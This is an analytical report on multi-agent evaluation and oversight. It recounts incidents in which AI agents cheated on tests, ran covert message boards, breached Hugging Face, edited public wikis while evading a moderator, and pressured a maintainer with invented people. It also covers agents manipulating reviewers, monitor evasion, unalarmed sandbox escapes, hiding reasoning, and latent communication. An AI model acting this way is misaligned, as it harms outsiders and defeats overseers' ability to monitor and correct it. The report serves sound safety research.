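In August, Anderson wrote that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. Anderson named only two exceptions in developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models. One was the "basic multi-agent capability evaluations" in the Opus 5 card. The other was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing simulated businesses.

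That count was slightly too low, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 had already described a search test in which Opus directed other Claude models as subagents. But the broader criticism fits the Opus 5 card well. Anthropic writes there that its risk assessment begins with "capability evaluations of individual models". The team results appear in the chapter on general capabilities, near the tests of office work and chart reading, not in the chapters on catastrophic risk and cyberattacks. Anthropic also ran the team tests on a pre-release configuration without the usual safety classifiers, and warns that the results are useful for comparing arrangements but not as absolute scores.

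Besides BrowseComp, the Opus 5 card covers a team version of ProgramBench, in which agents must rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Anthropic used 166 of the 200 tasks and compared a single agent with two kinds of team. In the first, five equal agents saw the whole task, worked in separate copies of the code and exchanged messages. In the second, a lead agent could create any number of subagents, which saw only the instructions it gave them. The five-agent team reached an average score of 0.6 in less than half the time the single agent took, and the lead agent with subagents had the highest final score. Both teams used more tokens than the single agent, and Anthropic didn't compare either with independent agents using the same total number of tokens, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from communication and how much from extra computation.

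Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, again includes tests of teams on ProgramBench. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The card also reports that monitoring of the company's own use of the model caught very rare cases of Mythos 5.1 launching subagents with permission checks switched off. Mowshowitz discusses one section of the November release's alignment assessment under the heading "The Anti-Swarm", which suggests that Anthropic now looks at how its models behave in groups as well as how they perform.

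Vending-Bench Arena shows why models' behaviour in groups needs its own test. According to Anderson, Claude lied to other agents, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. A model can't form a cartel without other agents, so testing one agent alone would have had little chance of finding the problem.

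System cards describe a model at release, but developers keep building new systems around it. OpenAI (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity capability in its safety policy. At the end of September, the company updated the model's safety report with an appendix on dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Developers could use similar updates to report group evaluations when they begin to sell teams of agents. Tests of mixed teams would also fit well in Anthropic's periodic risk reports, which cover all its models together.

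The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act, gives developers some reason to test groups of models, though it doesn't prescribe such a test. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should elicit a model's abilities with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those of its expected use and, where misuse is the concern, match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage. A developer whose customers run teams of agents would find it hard to meet that standard by testing a single agent on a small budget. But if it could show that a single agent with more tokens does at least as well as the team, it might have a reasonable defence for not testing the team.

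### Whether scores alone predict ability in a group

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* that a model's score when tested alone doesn't predict how well its groups will do. If it did, evaluators could skip most group tests. They tested 41 open models from the Qwen and Llama families, released from 2023 to 2025, with 0.5 to 235 billion parameters. Four tests covered mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. Two covered other people's beliefs and emotions, and one had 198 questions about how to coordinate with a partner in four games.

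| Change between generations | Ordinary tests | Understanding others |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, about 8 billion parameters (Qwen to Qwen3) | 23% to 64% | 44% to 55% |
| Qwen, about 72 billion parameters (Qwen to Qwen2.5) | 42% to 71% | 57% to 67% |

Coordination improved even less. Coordination scores for models with about 8 billion parameters stayed between 20% and 35% from the first Qwen to Qwen2.5, and from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. Models that scored 60% to 80% on the ordinary tests had widely different coordination scores, although the two kinds of score tended to rise together.

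The title claims more than these tests can show, because no model in the study read another's output. Each one answered written questions alone, including the questions about coordination, so all seven tests are single-model evaluations by the definitions used here. The study shows that some skills useful in groups improved more slowly than mathematics and programming did, so an evaluator should not use a mathematics score to estimate them. It doesn't measure how well groups of these models perform. The coordination test also has only 198 questions, which makes a score of 30% uncertain by about six percentage points either way, so chance accounts for some of the scatter.

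Experiments with real groups support the same conclusion more strongly. The Claude models in Anthropic's hidden-profile test would have ranked equal if tested alone, but their groups performed very differently. In *Compositional RL*, too, a model's solo score did not predict well how much it helped a group. Kim and colleagues found that a single agent's accuracy helps predict its team's score. This is compatible with the other results because a model that scores well alone usually gives its team a high baseline, while other abilities determine how much teamwork adds to or subtracts from it.

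Safe behaviour may be harder to predict than performance. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even if each agent in it does. Anderson also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model alone. Showing that one agent will stop when told to therefore does not show that a team will.

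### Testing influence between agents

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) presents a set of tests for one kind of group behaviour, one agent's ability to steer another. The paper distinguishes three methods. *Persuasion* uses arguments or framing, *deception* introduces false information, and *coercion* threatens penalties and then imposes them.

In three of the five test settings, an agent asks a reviewer to approve something that breaks the rules. This is either a data-handling proposal that conflicts with a privacy policy, code with a security flaw, or a scientific report that departs from its registered plan. The reviewer has the relevant documents and would normally reject the request. In the other two, the agents are equals who negotiate a meeting time for their users or work side by side on AI safety research with a shared forum.

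Smith and colleagues told the first agent which method to use and compared the outcome with runs without that instruction. They ran each combination of models and scenarios 100 times per condition in the first four settings. The table gives the average rise in the reviewer's approval rate across the three review settings. The second column includes only runs in which the agent attempted the assigned method and broke none of its other instructions.

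| Method | All runs | Valid attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | +31.2 points | +35.5 points |
| Persuasion | +18.9 points | +17.7 points |
| Coercion | +5.7 points | +15.0 points |

Persuasion worked best on code review and worst on the scientific report. No model was consistently the most persuasive. Most models that tried coercion made explicit threats, including some to harm a named person, but reviewers never gave a threat as their reason for approving.

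The design inflates these effects somewhat. An ordinary run ended with the reviewer's first decision, but an agent trying to influence the reviewer could continue after a rejection, until the reviewer had sent four messages. A reviewer with a fixed 10% chance of approving at each of four decisions would approve 34% of the time without being influenced. The coercion runs offer a rough check. They allowed the same extra chances but raised approval by only 5.7 points overall, so repetition alone probably explains only a small part of the rise from deception, unless threats made reviewers less willing to approve.

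Among equals, deception again worked best. In the scheduling test, it raised the first agent's average outcome by almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Persuasion and coercion gained little overall because more negotiations ended without a deal. Smith and colleagues tested only persuasion in the research setting. With it, the share of runs in which the other agent changed its research direction rose by 21.4 percentage points.

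These experiments measure what models can do when instructed to manipulate, not how often they would do it unprompted. They still show a limit of testing a reviewer alone. A developer could find that a reviewer rejects nearly all of several hundred flawed proposals, then put it in charge of approving other agents' work. Its error rate could then be far higher, because those agents can argue back. The same applies to a critic in a verify-and-refine loop if its developer has measured its false acceptances only on finished work. A critic that sees only the author's work, as QED's verifier did, gives the author much less opportunity to persuade it.

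## The 2026 incidents in which agents shared findings

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work alone left messages for one another in three separate incidents. Two involved OpenAI's agents, and the third involved copies of Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test. The incidents show frontier models exchanging findings where evaluators had assumed they couldn't. They have no control groups because nobody planned them as experiments.

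### The message board behind the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment without direct internet access. But all the agents could fetch software from the same internal store, and they discovered they could leave notes for one another in it.

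METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, is based on six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 trajectories. Between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attackers ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

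The agents tried to pass the test by cheating. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation* that within four hours they had a cheat that let them work out the flag for every task without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scoring program would read their trajectories and reject a flag obtained that way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, but the agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked.

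The agents got working passwords, shared tools and experimental results from each other. One agent became a coordinator and issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure the models' full ability. When it later ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on a sample of the attack runs, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. During the incident, network scanning, an outage and unusual account activity set off alarms. The agents discussed the board openly in their reasoning, where one wrote, "We've found other agents!", but none of those alarms checked for messages between agents.

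### When OpenAI knew

Early accounts disagree about whether OpenAI knew it was shutting down a message board. Two of its staff, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, described the incident at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from the talk that agents restored the board after engineers had shut it down. But Anderson wrote that OpenAI had cleared the first board without detecting it. OpenAI's technical report, published three weeks after the talk, shows that people at the company knew different things.

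| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | One team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | Responders traced a network alert to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5–6 | Responders to an outage found that agents had taken control of the software store | OpenAI took the store offline and tightened access; testing resumed on July 7 |
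| July 19–20 | An alert about unusual account activity led to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |

Some staff had therefore seen the board almost eight weeks before OpenAI contained it. The company says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that the board existed or see why it mattered. OpenAI removed the board while repairing the damage from a break-in, and agents built a new one the day after testing resumed.

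*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, concludes that OpenAI teams saw the board more than once and chose not to halt work or tell their superiors. OpenAI confirms a decision in June not to stop the run. It describes what the team saw in May but reports no decision from that month. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

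*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) describes the agents as working together for months before the attack. The first note asking another agent for help dates from May 12, ten weeks before containment. Those ten weeks cover many separate training and test runs, so the practice of leaving notes outlasted any one team of agents.

OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to learn that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords that OpenAI's agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training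 and use of the research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported a month later that OpenAI was still pausing some work and had delayed the release of Astra.

### Answers on public wikis

In the second incident, agents were doing timed research on the web. Each was supposed to find its answers alone, and a network filter was supposed to let them read websites but not change them. As Willison recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found that agents had been editing public wikis anyway. The agents mostly used a dormant site for German software developers, where they posted answers so that others could finish in time.

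A human moderator noticed the pages on June 2 and cleaned them up. In the week from June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits, or nearly 80 an hour. When they saw that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies under names beginning with ZZZ.

The edits stopped on June 22, except for a brief return in early July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, somebody there may have known about the wiki in June, but the edits would also have stopped if the run had simply finished. Reuters, in a story that Willison quotes, reported on September 4 that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Its unnamed sources also said that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an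 investigation, but that denial doesn't cover the others who reportedly resisted one.

The public found out three months after the moderator did, and only because outsiders had searched the open web for agents. The filter limited the kinds of request the agents could send, but someone still needed to read what they wrote. Anyone could have done so, because the pages were public.

Volunteers have since found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports likely agent activity on at least 14, including the wiki of a school chemistry class. Most have only a handful of posts, and nobody has traced most of them to a particular company. When the article was published, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki and had promised a framework for disclosing similar events. Larsen said OpenAI should have reported the German wiki incident immediately.

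### Notes left between runs of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what attackers could do with new models. In July it asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated company network. It ran the test 122 times, 43 of them with Mythos 5, and each agent was supposed to work alone. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

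One agent also left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these, which gave them ready-made accounts, but AISI doesn't report that this helped any of them solve the challenge.

The activity began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, not from the messages between agents. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

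Anthropic first replied that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about safe testing, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations of the model's behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. The study was about the attack on outsiders, but the same problem applies to notes that agents share, because a monitor that accepts an agent's stated reasons can accept invalid ones.

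### Scores from runs that were not independent

When agents read each other's notes, a single-model evaluation becomes a group evaluation, and nobody records the change. On the timed research test, an agent could get credit for another agent's answer that it found on a wiki. ExploitGym scores could have been distorted much more. If METR is right that OpenAI never built the check the agents expected, any agent could have passed by submitting a flag from the universal cheat, and the agents' mistaken belief that the check existed did more to prevent this than the scorer did.

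Sharing findings can also lower scores. Some ExploitGym agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that other agents could learn from the results. When a capable agent ruins its run this way, the run counts as a failure, and the average score understates what the agent could have done alone.

The scores also become less certain than they look. By the formula for effective group size, 43 runs whose results have a correlation of only 0.1 carry about as much information as

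$$\frac{43}{1+42\times 0.1}\approx 8$$

independent runs. (The 0.1 is invented; AISI has not published a correlation.) An evaluator who calculates the margin of error from 43 runs would make it less than half as wide as it should be.

Discarding every run that involved the message board would inflate the average score. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. A model that solves 350 tasks scores 39% on the full test, but would score 50% if the 198 unsolved tasks were excluded because their runs were contaminated. The remedy is to rerun the tasks with the agents properly separated.

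### How much the agents gained from each other

The best evidence of a gain comes from experiments that a lone agent can't run. An agent can learn how the scorer treats a submission only by submitting, and that ends its run. Agents on the board set up signals that would report back to the others after their own runs ended. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Sharing discoveries also helped. OpenAI says that agents first got onto the internet in May partly by using information from the board. On July 11, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, another reproduced it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to build on it.

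None of this measures how much the agents gained from sharing findings. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, enough to make rare discoveries likely without any communication. On July 9, two agents independently gained control of the machines running their sandboxes, so that step didn't require communication. In Anthropic's controlled search for software flaws, communicating agents had no clear advantage per token. Anderson argues that coordination helps more in real attacks than in such searches. That is plausible, because an attack is a chain of steps, and one agent can steal a password that lets another take the next step.

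METR is cautious about its judgment. The agents never found the general way past the scorer they were looking for, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them. METR also had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and warns that these copies may have overstated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. For the wiki and the AISI test, the public evidence shows that agents used what others had left, but not how much this improved their results.

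### Whether the agents were misbehaving before they met

Most of the ExploitGym agents were already trying to cheat when they found the board. They usually had an impossible task and came across the notes while looking for a way around it. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part the harder their task was and the longer they could reason. At least 20,000 agents must have been running, so the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them, and they were hardly a random sample. Agents also didn't need encouragement to use a stranger's password. On May 13, when the first notes had barely begun to circulate, an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to search for a missing file.

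The board seems to have made the agents go further. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined in. Many recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but went ahead because they expected it to help everyone cheat and were inclined to help their peers. It seems unlikely that nearly all of them would have attacked the same company on the same day without the board. But agents already willing to cheat may be unusually easy to recruit, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how an agent with an ordinary, solvable task would respond to the same invitation.

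### OpenAI's explanation: training as subagents

OpenAI trains its models to hand tasks to subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. It believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. It reviewed the reasoning from one training run behind the research model and found rare cases in which agents communicated through improvised channels. The overall rate of these cases stayed fairly flat during training, but serious ones, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour, which would have made it more common.

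A simpler explanation also fits the evidence. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks has reason to use any answer it finds, including one left by another agent, even if it was never taught teamwork. Anderson points out that Anthropic's agents also shared resources. But if Anthropic trains its models as subagents in a similar way, which Anderson thinks likely, that case can't show which explanation is right. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the collaboration tool could help settle the question.

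OpenAI's chronology suggests that findings may also have spread through training. The agents that built the new board on July 8 were copies of a model that had been in training while the first board was working. It is still unclear how so many agents found the obscure German site in the wiki case, but Willison raises the possibility that training had stored its location in the model's weights. If so, deleting the pages would not have been enough, because every new copy of the model would still have the location in its weights.

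## What monitoring exchanges between models would require

To oversee a group of agents, a developer has to record what they exchange, combine the records, read them, and work out what each exchange changed. The agents in the 2026 incidents wrote their messages in plain text, but no alarm covered the places where they left them.

### What a record has to hold

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, counts any channel through which one agent can affect another as a link between them. Links include direct messages, calls to other programs, files that both agents can open, notes that one run saves for the next, and outside websites where agents can post. A log of the official messaging tool covers only the direct messages.

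A file can mislead a group more than a message would. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in 2025 while planning an event. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, although humans repeatedly told them there was no list. A chat log would include o3's claim but not the file that made it convincing.

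A useful record of an exchange has five parts. The examples are invented.

| Part | Example | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Agent 14, working for the billing team | Many agents can run the same model, so the model's name does not identify one |
| Readers | Agents 9 and 22 | Only agents that read the text can have acted on it |
| Times | Written at 10:02, read at 10:05 and 11:40 | Anything an agent did before reading was not an effect |
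| Content | The full text of version 2 of the file | Somebody may edit or delete the file later |
| What each reader did next | Agent 9 ran the script in the file, agent 22 carried on as before | Most messages may have no effect |

The easiest detail to leave out of a record of these exchanges is who read each item. A wiki, for example, keeps a public history of its edits but not of who opened each page. Without that information, investigators have to treat every agent as a possible reader of every item. The message board behind the Hugging Face attack had 1,200 agents and 70,000 items, which makes about 84 million possible pairs of agent and item.

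Developers can capture messages most easily when all channels run through software they control. They can then limit agents to approved tools and sites and log each request. Messages are also easier to check when agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. But agents can open new channels during a run. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs planted instructions in text that an agent would read. The agent set up a new chat connection and began taking messages from the attacker over Telegram. A list of channels made at launch would not have included that connection.

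Companies that rent AI models can record less than the models' developers can. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems while they run, reports that OpenAI gives outside users only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning by default. A company that builds a team of agents from these models can keep every message the agents send, but not the full reasoning behind the messages.

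### Joining the records

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when one agent fails to log in to an account ten times. Forty agents use a forum to agree that each will try three passwords. The group makes 120 attempts, but no agent comes near the limit. A reviewer who opened a single trajectory would see three failed logins, which could be an honest mistake.

To catch this, the developer has to join the records. One way is to give every message and every version of a file its own number, and log that number whenever an agent reads the item. An investigator can then start from a harmful action and work backwards. Suppose agent D paid the wrong supplier. D had read a summary by agent C, C had read a spreadsheet that agent B edited, and B had copied the account number from a fraudulent web page. C and D acted reasonably on the information they had, so an investigator could not find the cause from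 their trajectories alone.

Reid and colleagues give three reasons such a search can fail. The record may have gaps, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better records help with the first two problems, but in the third case investigators can only attribute the outcome to the group.

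Joined records also allow alarms for the whole group, such as a limit on total failed logins per account. Some of these alarms don't require reading messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by about 36% after the sellers adopted pricing software. The programs, which were not language models, had no direct way to communicate. Reading messages would therefore reveal nothing, but comparing prices across sellers might reveal signs of collusion. Such comparisons would also produce false alarms, since sellers with the same costs can move their prices together without colluding.

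An organisation that runs all the agents can require every log to use the same numbering. When agents from several companies work together, each company holds only its own part of the chain. Reid and colleagues propose that the companies share a system of agent identities and a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each company would sign its own entries cryptographically. A signature shows who vouched for an entry but doesn't prove that it's true. Comparing the two sides of an exchange can reveal some errors, because if one company's log records a message sent and the other's records no arrival, at least one of them is incomplete or wrong.

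On the open internet, nobody can make agents identify themselves. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers linked the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents per person. Agreement among many accounts there may therefore represent very few independent sources. Technical standards for digital credentials already exist, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Websites had a similar problem with security certificates until Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically and for free.

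### Reading millions of words

The team of 45 agents that searched for software flaws in Anthropic's experiment used 27 million tokens, or about 20 million words at about three quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 1,350 hours, or about 34 working weeks, to read them all. Reading only the team's messages would take less time, because most of the tokens were not messages, but a reviewer who wants to know what a message led to has to read some of the rest too.

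Reading a random sample of trajectories saves time, but it rarely captures both sides of an exchange. If reviewers of a large system pick 2% of trajectories at random, their chance of getting both sides of a given exchange is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. It is better to pick a few groups of agents that read each other's work and review each group together.

People also get worse at reviewing as the volume grows. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers come to trust a system that is usually right, and how they start approving requests by reflex when the requests keep coming. They suggest capping each reviewer's load, sending people only the serious cases, and including known bad examples to see how many the reviewers catch.

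Other models therefore have to do most of the reading. A monitor that read each trajectory once, after the run, would process the same 27 million tokens. This would probably cost less than the run, because reading costs less than writing, but it would come too late to stop anything. Checking during the run costs more because the monitor has to keep rereading. Each of the 45 agents used 600,000 tokens on average, so a monitor that checked an agent after every 10,000 tokens would make an average of 60 checks per agent.

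| What the monitor reads at each check | Tokens read for all 45 agents | Multiple of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest 10,000 tokens | 27 million | 1 |
| The latest 50,000 tokens | 131 million | 4.8 |
| Everything the agent has produced so far | 824 million | 30.5 |

Reusing stored computation for text the monitor has already read can greatly reduce the computation the last option needs. With the other two, which need less computation, the monitor can miss the connection between an action and a message the agent read much earlier. All three options follow one agent at a time, so the monitor would also need the linked messages from other agents.

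False alarms add to the work of human reviewers. Suppose agents have 100,000 exchanges, 50 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 45 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 87 hours to check them all.

Joined records can reduce that number. Suppose the monitor also checks what the reader did next, with the same error rates, and alerts a person only when it flags both the message and the action. If its errors on the two are independent, the monitor raises about 40 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 80% are real. In practice, an unusual but harmless project could trigger both flags, which would make the improvement smaller. The rule would also miss a harmful message that no agent had acted on yet.

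UK AISI repeatedly revised a monitor for cheating to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples that people had found by hand. The monitor may still have missed cases, so the institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. In one cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off an ordinary security alert, which is a good reason to keep such alerts alongside model monitors.

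A monitor from the same model family as the agents may also share their errors, just as critics helped less when they came from the generator's family. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful exchanges. If their misses are independent, 1% get past both, but if the second monitor also misses half of what the first misses, 5% do. A monitor from another developer should help, although the false contact list in the AI Village spread among models from different companies.

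A monitor reads what the agents write, so they can try to persuade it, as agents did with the reviewers in Smith and colleagues' tests. Developers can lower this risk by having the monitor judge an action against the relevant rules before it reads the agent's reasons. Reid and colleagues also advise keeping monitors' scores out of the agents' training rewards, because agents trained to score well may learn to evade the monitor.

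### What a transcript shows about influence

Even a complete transcript, read in full, may not show which messages changed a decision. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three agents debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Some groups used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some used different GPT-5.6 models, and some mixed Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, two models with downloadable weights. Before debating, each agent chose one of the survey's answers. With each later reply, it reported how far it agreed with the other agent's message and which answer it now preferred. The other agents saw only the reply.

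Qian varied the tone of the debate by telling agents to look for common ground, telling them to test each other's positions hard, or giving them no instruction about tone. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly replies but only 10–19% of hostile ones. A model from another family, which did not see these reports, mostly judged the text of the replies the same way. But in 92–97% of cases, an agent's choice on its last turn was the same as at the start.

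In a second experiment with the mixed groups, Qian secretly told one agent to oppose its partner's main conclusion and recorded how the partner responded.

| Partner's response (300 cases each) | Ordinary debate | Forced objection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agrees with the message | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Leans towards disagreeing | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Changes its chosen answer | 6.4% | 7.7% |

A monitor that counted expressions of agreement to measure influence would mostly measure tone. Strong agreement with an objection to the agent's own view was informative, however, because agents switched answers in 55–100% of such cases, though each of these figures comes from 20 cases or fewer. A monitor should therefore record an agent's decision before and after each message, and look closely at explicit concessions.

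Qian's study shows that the tone of a transcript is a poor guide to influence, but it doesn't show that agents rarely influence each other. Its questions have no correct answers, and all the agents had the same information. In some of the mathematics debates described earlier, small models revised their answers much more often. A message containing a working password would probably also change its reader's behavior far more than an opinion would.

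A change after a message doesn't prove influence either, since the agent might have changed its mind anyway. The developer could test this by rerunning the agent from just before the message arrived, sometimes with the message and sometimes with neutral text in its place. If the agent attacks a server in 18 of 20 reruns with the message and 4 of 20 without it, the message clearly made an attack more likely. Qian used a small version of this test. Qwen3.8-27B rated its own earlier statement about one point lower on a seven-point scale after an objection than after filler text, though it almost always kept its answer. Reruns of a long task would take much more compute, and they require a saved copy of the agent's context and environment, which is rarely possible when the agent was using live websites.

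### Reasoning that leaves less text

Investigators can also look for a message's effect in the written reasoning of the model that read it. This evidence is becoming less complete, and it was never fully reliable, because a model's written reasoning can differ from what determines its answer. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, described how oversight might weaken. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were already weakening in pre-release tests, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

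A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

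Another test had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version had its safeguards off but refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated steps. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers usually have monitors read both actions and reasoning, so this test shows what may happen if the reasoning stops being useful.

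*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the results suggest that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as developers build more capable models.

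An agent may therefore use another agent's message without mentioning it. The message itself remains readable as long as the agents communicate in text.

### Exchange without text

Models can also exchange the numbers they compute internally. As a model reads, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The model stores these in its *KV cache* so it can refer back to earlier text without processing it again. When agents exchange text, the sender turns its internal state into words and the receiver computes a new cache from them. In *latent communication*, the receiver gets the sender's internal numbers directly.

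The main attraction of sharing caches instead of text is speed, because a model has to write a message one token at a time. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache into a form that another model can use. They timed both cache sharing and text messages on two very small models.

| Average time per question, in milliseconds | Text | Cache |
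|---|---|---|
| Sender reads the question | 21 | 20 |
| Sender writes a message | 1,312 | 0 |
| The network converts and merges the caches | 0 | 90 |
| Receiver reads its input | 32 | 27 |
| Receiver writes the answer | 231 | 308 |
| Total | 1,596 | 445 |

In the text version, writing the message took up 82% of the time. Across all the models tested, exchanging caches was 2.5 times as fast as exchanging text and about 3–5% more accurate.

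*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that removes text from the agents' reasoning as well. Normally a model turns the numbers from its last layer into a token and reads that token back in. In LatentMAS, the agent feeds those numbers back in directly, after a simple conversion, for up to 80 steps. The program then places the agent's whole cache in front of the next agent's. Only the last agent writes any text. The method needs no training, but all the agents must run the same model. Compared with teams that exchanged text, it was about four times as fast and used 71–84% fewer output tokens.

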